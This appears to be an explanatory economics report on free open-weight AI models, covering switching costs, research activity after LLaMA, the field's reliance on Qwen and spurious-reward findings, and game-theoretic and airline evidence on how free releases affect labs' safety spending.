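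Changing models still takes work. The obstacles Taboga lists are chat histories, stored permissions, and tests and instructions tuned to one model's behaviour. The start-up Lindy nevertheless moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, reportedly to save several million dollars. A company that has fine-tuned an open model is more tied to it, because the changed weights don't work in another model and the company would have to repeat the training.

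Most companies rely mainly on one model, even though switching is fairly easy. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used at least two models in the latest month of its data. Demirer and colleagues found that even among firms that used several models, most used one of them more than 90% of the time. They also found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly took traffic from older Sonnet models, so some customers stay with a developer while changing models. Individuals spread their use more widely. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, 82.4% used two or more AI assistants.

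### How PyTorch overtook TensorFlow

An early lead built on open software can disappear even when users benefit from choosing the same software as each other. Google released its TensorFlow library in November 2015. Meta, then called Facebook, released PyTorch in early 2017, when TensorFlow already had many more users, tutorials and published programs. By 2019, most papers naming either library at the leading machine-learning conferences used PyTorch.

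Researchers found PyTorch much easier to work with. In the original TensorFlow, a programmer first described a whole calculation and then ran it, so an error could surface far from the line that caused it. PyTorch ran each line immediately. Google made TensorFlow 2 work in a similar way in 2019, but many users had to rewrite their code for the new version, so switching to PyTorch instead took less extra work. Researchers also start new programs often, so they could adopt PyTorch for the next project without converting the last one. Companies that had built TensorFlow into their products switched more slowly.

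In the taste model, PyTorch's quality advantage, q, was greater than b − t for researchers, so they switched despite TensorFlow's larger following. This is evidence against the claim in *MCP vs A2A in 2026* that the winning protocol is usually the one that ships first and gains users before others can catch up. But a library is easier to replace than a protocol, because a researcher can switch libraries without asking anyone else to change. TensorFlow's decline is therefore a better guide to the future of Qwen or DeepSeek than to the future of MCP.

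TensorFlow's loss to PyTorch offers only limited reassurance to a smaller lab, because PyTorch came from another very large firm, which could pay engineers to improve it for years without charging users.

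## How does a free model change what researchers and smaller labs study?

A free model can change how much research people do, which problems they work on and how varied the work is. Suppose 100 people work in a field, 60 on training base models and 40 on adapting them. After a free release, 150 people work there, 30 on training and 120 on adapting. The amount of research has risen by half and shifted towards adaptation. But the field has become less varied, since the chance that two people picked at random do the same kind of work has risen from 52% to 68%.

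Researchers became more active after Meta released LLaMA. A study of laboratory mice suggests that easier access to a research tool can also make research more varied. But in one busy area of AI research, nearly all experiments use the same family of free models, and some of their results did not hold for other families.

### Activity after the release of LLaMA

Besides studying why firms release models, Habibi examined what researchers did after LLaMA came out on 24 February 2023. Papers and patents appear too late to link to a single event, so he counted weekly contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Most contributions are changes to code, but reviews of other people's code also count.

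He compared about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for papers about language models with about 4,800 who had worked on popular projects outside AI, such as the Go programming language. He left out Meta's employees. For each person and week, he calculated

change = (contributions that week − usual contributions) / usual contributions

where "usual" means the person's weekly average before the release. Someone who went from four contributions a week to six would score 0.5, or 50%. The estimated effect is how much more the average score rose among language-model researchers than in the other group.

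Habibi's main estimate is a 120% rise in contributions, with a range of 40% to 140% across different methods and periods. These percentages make the change sound larger than it was, because going from one contribution every five weeks to one a week counts as a 400% rise. The estimate amounts to about 0.8 extra contributions per person per week. Habibi aimed to show that a release can stimulate research, not to measure the effect precisely.

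Language-model researchers were already becoming more active than the other group before LLaMA came out. ChatGPT, released twelve weeks earlier, had drawn a lot of attention to the field. When Habibi allowed each group its own steady trend, the estimate rose slightly, to 134%. A method that also allows for more complicated earlier patterns gave 111%. But data from before the release could not show whether interest in language models was about to accelerate anyway.

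OpenAI released GPT-4 only 18 days after LLaMA, so Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data that stopped just before GPT-4's release. The estimate fell to 34% or 62%, depending on how he treated trends. He also found no jump in activity after GPT-4's release. But the shorter analysis excluded the first week after LLaMA's release, when activity dropped, perhaps because researchers were trying out the new model. Excluding that week raises the estimate and leaves only about ten days of post-release data.

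The study also had no record of who used LLaMA. It is good evidence that activity rose around the time of the release, but weaker evidence that the release caused the rise.

Total contributions, which include work on private projects, rose among both academics and company researchers. The estimated effect on changes to public code was 0.43 for academics and 0.27 for company researchers, but only the academic figure was statistically significant. The company sample was smaller and its estimate imprecise, so the true effects could be equal. If the difference is real, LLaMA helped company researchers do more work without leading them to share much more of it.

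None of these numbers measures variety. A hundred people fine-tuning LLaMA for a hundred different problems can make as many contributions as a hundred people working on the same one. To study variety, Habibi would have needed to compare the subjects of the code or papers before and after the release.

### Easier access to engineered mice

The closest evidence on variety in research comes from biology. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the rights to two important kinds of engineered mice. OncoMice are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let a researcher switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's terms burdened academics because the company could claim a share in later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont reached agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made both kinds much easier for academics to use.

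*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) treated these agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists usually introduce a new mouse in a paper, and later users of the mouse cite that paper, so citations show which research used it. The study compared citations to papers on mice covered by the agreements with citations to papers on other mice, before and after access became easier. This comparison isolates the effect of easier access if citations to the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

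Research using the newly accessible mice increased significantly. More new researchers took it up, and they explored more varied lines of work. An earlier version of the paper attributes the increase to this variety. Murray and colleagues also found that scientists created no fewer new mice after the agreements, so easier access to existing tools did not seem to discourage people from making new ones.

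The same mechanism could work for AI models. When an owner controls access to a tool, people need approval for each use or have to follow terms set in advance. This probably deters people with unusual ideas the most, because they can't yet show that the idea is worth the trouble. Anyone with a model's weights can try such an idea without asking permission, within the limits of the licence.

Access to a model's weights also makes more kinds of research possible. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models. They identified eight ways of using a model, five of which were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internals mostly needed the weights too. Researchers with closed models used them almost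 only for prompting, which means sending a model text and studying its replies. Prompting doesn't need the weights. Because the 258 papers were chosen for needing weights, the comparison shows what weights allow but not how often researchers use them.

There are reasons to expect a different result with AI models. The mice already existed, so the agreements changed only the terms of access. When Meta released LLaMA, researchers got a new model and free access to it at the same time, so it is harder to separate the effect of openness from the effect of a better model.

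An academic who creates a new strain of research mouse gains mainly from papers and recognition, and loses little when others use the mouse freely, but a lab that trains a base model usually has to earn money from it. Because of this difference in incentives, the steady supply of new mice is poor evidence that labs will keep training new base models when they have to compete with free ones.

The most important difference between AI models and research mice is that one AI model can replace many others. An AI researcher can use one general model for mathematics, law and translation, whereas a biologist who studies diabetes can't switch to a mouse bred for cancer research, however cheap it is. Researchers could therefore ask a wider range of questions with each AI model while the field relied on fewer models. Murray and colleagues measured the variety of work that followed from each mouse, so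 their results don't rule this out.

### Which models appear in research papers

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) has the largest count of the models that scientists use. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000, published between January 2023 and June 2026, whose research used a language model. He used software to exclude papers that only mentioned a model or were written with help from one.

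Dunivin also separated papers that used one model family from those that used several. Authors who use one family have usually picked it as a tool, while those who use several are often comparing them.

| Model family | Share of one-family papers, 2026 | Share of several-family papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
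| Gemini (Google) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

In 2023, GPT models accounted for 80.9% of papers that used only one model family, so two such papers picked at random had at least a 65% chance of using the same family. By the first half of 2026, that chance had fallen to about 26%. The share of papers that used several families rose from 45% to 64%.

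Most researchers had relied on a single company's closed models, but their choice of models has become much more varied since 2023. Free models account for a good deal of this change. In 2026, 44.0% of papers that used only one model family used an open-weight one, though Gemini and Claude also gained share.

Among open models, though, Qwen accounted for half of the choices in one-family papers. Llama's share of one-family papers fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026. Qwen's lead in research is much smaller than its lead in downloads. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, against 227 million for Meta's models so far that year. The ratio of downloads is about 13 to 1, but Qwen appeared in only about two and a half times as many one-family papers as Llama. Download totals are a poor measure of how far research has concentrated on one model.

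Researchers' location also affects which model they choose. After adjusting for date and subject, Dunivin estimated that authors at Chinese institutions had a 37.1% chance of choosing a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% for authors with no apparent link to China. These figures are rough because he had country data for only about 40% of the year's papers that used only Qwen models. If they are broadly right, researchers in different countries may settle on different free models, which would keep some variety across the field.

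In some research areas, nearly everyone uses the same model family, which the average across all of science doesn't show. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews research on how reinforcement learning is affected by mistakes in the program that grades a model's answers. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Some also used other families, but a peculiarity of Qwen could still affect almost the whole literature.

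### Random rewards and Qwen

Qwen has such a peculiarity. To improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning, researchers usually have it answer each problem several times, then check the answers with a program and adjust the weights to make correct answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of bad rewards.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that specialises in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4% before this training.

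| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. After testing the two specialised Qwen models, Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. Bad rewards often helped the general Qwen models too, but they almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

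They also tried two of other researchers' recently published training methods. One rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trained it on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed to improve the other model families. A researcher who had tested either method only on Qwen would have had good evidence for concluding, wrongly, that it worked on models in general.

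Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen's existing tendency to work through problems by writing computer code, which it could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with bad rewards raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to more than 90%.

In a later version of the paper, the researchers explained how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training method limits how much a single update can change the probability of each word, often to about 20% of its current value. A word with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. In their view, this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do, and this model's existing habits happened to be useful.

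Other researchers have confirmed the difference between Qwen and Llama but disagree about the cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2026) reproduced the gains on Qwen and the failure on Llama, and attributed the difference to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, neither model could complete any of the problems. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought reliable gains.

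The low starting score is another problem. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen did much better without the standard chat formatting, so part of the later gain may only have come from the model getting used to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a similar objection to several reinforcement-learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the score the original model could reach with better prompting.

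Two other teams found that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used them to improve a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, while a smaller Qwen model did not make similar gains. They concluded that random rewards help strong models but not weak ones, whatever their family. They also improved Qwen after removing the limit on each update, which contradicts Shao and colleagues' explanation. Their other positive case, QwQ, is weaker evidence that the effect extends beyond Qwen, because Alibaba's Qwen team also made that model.

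Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the effect of training with random rewards can depend on how far a model's training has already progressed. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after it had started on more selective data. When both versions were trained on the same answers, written by the later version, and the same random rewards, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the test used newly generated problems, leaked questions can't fully explain the gains. Results varied widely between runs, though, so the best runs overstate the typical gain.

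Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled. It is probably not unique to Qwen, since some versions of Llama and OLMo respond too. Whatever the cause, a result from one model may depend on that model's training data, its tendencies or the stage it had reached, and researchers can't tell which without trying other models.

A popular free base model can therefore lead to many studies that seem to confirm each other but share the same error. Ten research groups that test ten methods on Qwen provide less independent evidence than ten groups that use different model families. However, other researchers chose to rely so heavily on one model, and free weights also made it possible to find the error. Shao and colleagues could compare ten models only because Alibaba, Meta and Ai2 had all published weights, and they could not have run the same experiments on closed models.

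### Why competing labs choose the same problems

Researchers who share a model can still study different problems, but competition may draw labs towards the same ones. In *The Direction of Innovation* (2017), the economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus showed that competing firms choose the wrong projects, both because they race towards easy ones to finish first and because they neglect those whose benefits would go largely to others.

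A race can reduce the variety of projects that labs pursue. Suppose two labs each choose between building a coding agent worth $100 million and a medical model worth $60 million. Every attempt has a 50% chance of success, and two labs that succeed at the same project split its value. If both choose coding, each expects $37.5 million. A lab that moved to medicine would expect only $30 million, so both stay with coding. Together they expect to create $75 million of value, but they would expect to create $80 million if one of them moved.

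Now suppose a large firm publishes a model that is already good at coding. A better coding agent is worth less than before, and what happens next depends on how much less:

- **$70 million.** If both labs stay with coding, each expects about $26 million. One of them does better by moving to medicine, so the labs now work on different problems.
- **$40 million.** A lab that works on coding alone expects $20 million, but one that shares medicine with its rival expects $22.5 million. Both move to medicine, and they are again working on the same problem.

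The free model may also make research easier. Suppose the value of a coding agent stays at $100 million, but labs can build on the free model and raise their chance of success at coding from 50% to 80%. Each lab then expects $48 million from coding and has even less reason to leave. In theory, then, whether a free model makes labs' research more varied depends on whether it mainly replaces what they were trying to build or mainly helps them build it.

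The Chinese start-ups show signs of becoming more different in some ways and more alike in others. 01.AI, Baichuan and StepFun moved into different industries as free models improved. But labs that still train large general models tend to advertise their results on the same kinds of coding and agent tests. Business strategies and test scores are only indirect evidence of what labs research, because two labs with different customers may use the same training methods. A better measure would compare what the labs publish papers about and how they divide their computing power before and after a release.

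The shift away from training base models, as at Character.AI, is easier to see. Good free weights let more people study how to adapt models, but may leave fewer labs able to study how the choice of training data affects them. Those effects are hard to study from weights alone. Wu and colleagues had to infer from Qwen's ability to complete test questions that the questions had leaked into its training data. Mao and colleagues could compare OLMo at different stages of training because Ai2 had published versions saved throughout.

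## In theory, does a free rival model raise or lower safety spending?

Economic theory gives no single answer, because a free model affects a smaller lab's safety spending through four channels that pull in different directions:

1. It makes winning less valuable. A lab that expects to earn less from a better model has less reason to rush, so it should be more careful.
2. It cuts the income that pays for safety work. It also leaves the lab with less to lose in an accident, so the lab should be less careful.
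3. It helps other labs catch up. In most economic models, having more close rivals makes each lab rush.
4. It makes capability cheap, so a lab has to sell something else. If customers will pay for safety, the lab should spend more on it.

The outcome depends largely on whether the release does more damage to the prize for winning or to the business the lab already has.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

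Suppose a lab spends a share x of its budget on speed and the rest, 1 − x, on safety. Its payoff is

(1 − x) × (V × x / (x + r) + F).

V is the prize for winning the race, and F is the value of the lab's existing business. A lab with speed x has an x / (x + r) chance of beating a rival with speed r. It has a 1 − x chance of avoiding a serious accident, which would make it lose both V and F. Moving faster therefore raises both the lab's chance of winning the race and its risk of losing everything. In this example, r is 0.5.

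| | Prize (V) | Existing business (F) | V/F | Best safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 10 | 5 | 2 | 79% |
| The release halves the prize | 5 | 5 | 1 | 89% |
| It also cuts the existing business | 5 | 1 | 5 | 71% |

If the free release shrinks only the prize, a rival lab becomes more careful because it has less to gain from speed and just as much to lose. But if the release also eliminates most of the lab's existing business, the lab has little left to protect and takes more risk than it did before.

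The share of the budget that the lab should spend on speed is

x = √(r × (1 + r) × V / (V + F)) − r.

Halving both V and F leaves x unchanged, so only their ratio matters. The safety share rises if the prize falls by a larger percentage than the existing business, and drops if the reverse happens. The percentages in the table mean little in themselves, because the example assumes that a lab spending nothing on safety is certain to have an accident.

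A larger share of a smaller budget can be less money. Suppose the lab's budget was $100 million before the release, and safety got about $79 million of it. If safety's share then rises to 89% but the budget drops below about $89 million, safety gets less than before. If the budget halves, safety gets $44 million. The lab isn't necessarily more dangerous as a result, because its spending on speed also falls, from $21 million to less than $6 million.

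V/F probably rises for a lab that earns most of its money by selling access to its own model. The best open model is about three months behind the best closed one, so it competes more with what the lab sells today than with the better model it hopes to sell next year. V/F likely falls for a lab that has moved into healthcare or phone software, because a free model can help that business.

### The reward for building a better model

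Some people argue that open models slow the AI race because they reduce what a lab can charge for a closed one. A simple calculation at least partly supports them. Suppose a customer values the best free model at $4 a day and a lab's closed model at $10. The lab can charge the difference, $6. If an upgrade made the closed model worth $13, the lab could charge $9.

| Value of the free model | Lab's price without the upgrade | Lab's price with the upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
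|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | $9 | $3 |
| $8 | $2 | $5 | $3 |
| $11 | $0 | $2 | $2 |

Improving the free model doesn't change a lab's gain from upgrading while the free model is worse than the lab's current one, but it reduces that gain once the free model is better. A release might therefore discourage a costly upgrade, just as it can deter a training run.

However, a better free model reduces the lab's income without the upgrade much more than it reduces the gain from upgrading. When the free model's value rises from $4 to $8, the gain (V in the budget example) stays at $3, but the existing income (F) falls by two-thirds, from $6 to $2. The lab therefore has less reason to upgrade carefully, though its incentive to upgrade is unchanged.

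A free model may also force a cautious lab to build a more dangerous product sooner. While the free model is weak, the lab can earn enough from its current product to put off the upgrade. Once the free model is worth $11, the lab must upgrade or close. The calculation also assumes that only one company sells closed models. Competition among several labs would already have pushed prices down, so a free model would take less income from each of them.

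### Gan's model of the prize and the pace

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies how fast labs choose to go when they compete for a prize but share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Faster research gets a lab to very advanced AI sooner, which improves its odds of winning the prize but leaves less time to learn how to make such systems safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

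If there is no catastrophe, each lab is worth B, and the winner gets an extra prize, Π. These correspond roughly to F and V in the budget example. A lab will accept another month of delay if the month reduces the total risk by at least

N × d + κ × (N − 1) × Π / (Π + N × B).

N is the number of labs, d is the monthly discount rate and κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could occur. The higher the threshold, the harder it is to persuade a lab to wait.

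Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth three times B. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. If a release halved the prize and left B unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 5.8 points. If the release also cut B by four-fifths, the threshold would rise to about 11.5 points. As in the budget example, the lab speeds up when its existing value falls by a larger percentage than the prize.

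Gan also calculated how labs would behave with smaller and larger prizes:

| Prize compared with B | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 49% |
| Three times | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times | 95% | 81% |

The chances are so high because Gan took the 75% in the middle row from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and repeats the main analysis with 25%, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

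The labs in Gan's model can't choose how much to spend on safety, which is a serious limitation for this question. Safety research gets a fixed 5% of their computing power. When Gan raised this to 25% for every lab, the labs responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. The theory suggests that a smaller prize gives labs more time to work on safety, but not that they will spend more on it.

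In the same theory, open source has a large effect, but only in an ideal form where every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research because any advance would move every lab forward. Labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The 18 months would lengthen to 69, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

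A dominant firm's release falls far short of this ideal. Gan points out that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private, and that rivals abroad can use what others publish. A single firm's release also doesn't oblige anyone else to publish. Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed when it released Muse Spark Open, so it gave up little of its lead and had as much reason to race as before.

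### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow anyone down

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why a lab may not slow down even if it believes the race could end in disaster for everyone. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the lab $100 billion, and the chance of one is 10% whichever lab builds the dangerous system. The lab's expected loss is then $10 billion whether it or its rival goes first. Because the loss is the same either way, only the prize for going first affects the lab's decision.

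If this is right, a release that shrinks the prize changes the one factor that still matters to the lab. But the loss cancels out only if catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first. A lab that thinks its rival is careless has an extra reason to race, and one that doubts its own safety methods has a reason to wait. The loss also doesn't cancel out in the budget example, where the lab's own safety spending determines the chance of an accident.

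### More rivals close behind

Free weights let a lab start from a good model that it could not have trained itself, so a release may increase the number of labs competing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects safety. The paper models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe.

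Suppose four firms with $3 billion each replace two firms with $6 billion each. The industry has the same total to spend, but the four firms together spend more of it on speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

With enough firms, the race continues even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for all of them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that leaving the race would not protect a firm from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

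Gan also finds that more labs speed up the race, though the theory assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50% and four spend 95%. One reason is that each added lab is another competitor to win the prize from. Another is Gan's assumption that each lab's share of the total risk shrinks as others join, so each lab ignores more of the danger it creates. Without that assumption, each lab can do less research when another joins, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

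Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, had earlier reached the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. He concluded that the danger is greatest with two competitors and that adding more makes them less reckless. His players choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a player that is stricter than its rivals gives up power without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all the players therefore choose the same restrictions.

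In Polborn's theory, the pressure to loosen restrictions a little further is

α × (N − 1) × W / (N × (N + W)).

Here N is the number of players, and α is how strongly a small advantage in power affects who wins. W is the value of winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. The table shows the pressure when α is 1.

| Number of players | W = 0.5 | W = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
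| 3 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

With a small prize, the pressure is greatest with two players, though three are almost as bad. But if the prize is worth five times the loss, three players are more reckless than two. The dividing line in the formula is W = 1, so two players are the worst case only if a player would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. That assumption is reasonable for human extinction but less so for accidents that would only bankrupt a small lab.

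The theories differ because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from. Polborn assumes that it comes entirely from the least careful lab. In that model, an extra lab that matches the others' restrictions adds no danger, and it makes a small advantage less likely to decide the winner. In Gan's main case, each lab adds to the danger. Gan's assumption is closer to the truth if free weights bring in many labs that each create a separate risk, but Polborn's may be closer if the main danger is one extremely powerful system.

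Even in Polborn's theory, a release could lower safety standards for everyone if it attracts a lab that values winning more than the current players do, because the player that values winning most determines the restrictions that all of them adopt. A smaller prize may not help, because if α is large enough, the players abandon all restrictions however little they value winning.

A lab's safety spending depends on how close its rivals are as well as how many there are. In the budget example with V at 10 and F at 5, the lab spends 83% on safety when its rival's speed is 0.1. The share drops to 79% when the rival's speed is 0.5, but rises to 85% when it is 1, because the lab is then unlikely to win whatever it does. *Information Hazards in AI Races* makes the similar point that a lab may take fewer risks if it learns it is far behind.

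A free model probably narrows the capability gaps between smaller labs, because they can all start from the same weights. It does less to narrow their gap with the leading closed labs, which can keep improving their own models. It may therefore intensify competition among small labs even if it leads some of them to stop trying to catch up with the leaders.

### When income falls

A lab with less income may spend less on safety even if it fully understands the risk. Safety work costs money now, but the accident it prevents might not have happened for years, so a lab that can't borrow may have to pay this month's salaries first.

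The owners of a nearly bankrupt company lose little from an accident, because their liability is limited to what the company is worth and other people bear the rest of the loss. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by 10 percentage points, which makes it worth $10 million to everyone affected. If the lab is worth $50 million, the measure saves its owners $5 million on average, so they gain by buying it. If a free model has reduced the lab's value to $5 million, the measure saves them only $500,000 on average, so they would lose money by buying it.

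Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* describes how airlines face the same temptation. An airline close to bankruptcy can cut safety spending immediately and still charge its usual fare, because passengers can't see the difference. Its accident rate may not visibly rise for several years.

But more money doesn't always make a race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm has room to pursue both speed and safety. When there are so many that AGI is no longer worth the risk, extra resources make it less safe. By the same logic, a free model that takes income from every lab would reduce safety in a race with few firms but could improve it in a crowded one.

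### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a way to test whether falling profits worsen safety, because governments record both their accidents and their finances. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (roughly, profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin so that losses caused by an accident would not be mistaken for its cause. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes, the difficult conditions in Alaska and changes over time.

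A 7.6-percentage-point increase in the margin was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

The result became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. Good managers might both earn profits and prevent accidents, which would make profitable airlines look safer even if money had no effect. Comparing an airline with itself rules out this explanation as long as its management stays about equally good. It doesn't rule out a change that affects both profits and safety, such as a new chief executive or a badly planned expansion.

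The link between profit and safety was clearest among small airlines. Rose's estimates imply that a 7.6-point fall in a small airline's margin is associated with between a sixth and a quarter more accidents, but she found no clear effect for large airlines. Accidents are so rare that this difference between small and large airlines could be due to chance, so she also examined less serious safety incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. A one-point rise in margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while higher profits at large airlines were associated with more reports. Incident reports are a weaker measure of safety than accidents, since a careful airline may report more of its problems.

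Rose suggests that small airlines may have had more trouble borrowing, or that government inspectors may have left them freer to choose how much to spend on safety. Both explanations could apply to small AI labs. After a bad year in AI, a company like Meta or Alibaba can pay for safety work with revenue from its other businesses, but a lab that sells only models can't.

Later research partly supports Rose. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more years of data from after 1978, when the United States stopped regulating fares and routes, and again reported an inverse relationship between profitability and accident rates. But Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU, where Madsen worked, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close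 to its target, and each 10% deviation in either direction went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident.

One possible reason is that a small saving on safety can help a company meet its target only if the company is already close. If labs behave the same way, a free model that slightly reduces a lab's income could be worse for safety than one that puts the lab's financial target far out of reach. Madsen's result also casts doubt on the idea that lower profits always mean less safety.

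The airline evidence covers only one of the four channels. Airlines don't face a competitor that gives away flights, and an airline whose profits fall still has to operate its planes safely, whereas a lab that loses profits to a free model may stop training its own, which removes some risks along with the money for controlling them. The studies also measure accidents rather than safety spending, so they can't show whether an airline with falling profits spent a smaller share of its budget on safety or just had a smaller budget.

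### Selling safety when capability is free

When two companies sell the same product, they compete on price until neither makes a profit. Savage explains that, in theory, both can earn more by offering different levels of safety. One serves customers who will pay extra for safety and the other serves those who want a low price, so neither has to match the other's price. A lab competing with a free model might likewise sell a safer one.

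Suppose a million customers could use a free model, and the most each would pay for a safer version is spread evenly between $0 and $10. The safer version costs a lab $2 per customer to provide, plus $1 million for safety research. At the most profitable price of $6, the lab sells to 400,000 customers and earns $1.6 million before paying for the research, leaving a profit of $600,000.

Now suppose only half of the customers can tell that the lab's model is safer. The others won't pay for a difference they can't see, so the lab earns $800,000 and loses $200,000 on the project. It would do better to cancel the research.

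Savage argues that airlines mostly face the second situation. Crashes are so rare that passengers can't use them to rank airlines, and even safety professionals find an airline's risk hard to measure. Large American airlines therefore have statistically indistinguishable safety records and seldom advertise safety. A study he cites found that after a crash, an American airline lost only about 10% to 15% of one month's demand. In Taiwan the loss was larger, about 22% a month for two and a half months, and other airlines lost customers too.

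Companies that can't compete on price usually compete on qualities that customers can see. Rose recounts economists' argument that American airlines concentrated on service when the government restricted price competition. A free model might similarly push rival labs to compete on speed, convenience and customer support. This would improve safety only where buyers can check it. A bank can test whether a model leaks customers' data, but it can't easily test whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and it may not be willing to pay to prevent that.

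*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how investing in safety can be profitable. In its setup, one provider supplies a model to several competing firms, which use it in their products. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers wrong legal advice. Such accidents lose the agency money and damage its reputation, and both the agency and the provider can make them rarer by training the model on more safety data.

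If the provider does little safety training, each firm raises the total to

k = (β × b × A / λ)^(1 / (1 + β)).

In this formula, b is the accident cost that more training could remove, and λ is the price of each training example. β measures how quickly accidents become rarer with more data, and A is how much the firm's profit rises when its costs fall. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors, so competition makes A larger than if the firms maximised their joint profit. With five firms, moderately similar products and β equal to 1, each firm chooses about 53% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit.

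Adding competitors does not necessarily raise safety spending, however. With the same products and the same value of β, going from two firms to ten lowers each firm's chosen level of safety by a third, because each sells less and so gains less from lower costs. Tsoy finds that competition encourages safety relative to the level that would maximise the industry's profit, not relative to the level firms would choose with fewer competitors.

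The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Suppose a $10 million safety programme would save each of ten firms $1.5 million, or $15 million in total. If the provider could recover only half of that through higher fees, it would lose $2.5 million on the programme and so wouldn't run it, even though the firms would gain by paying for it together.

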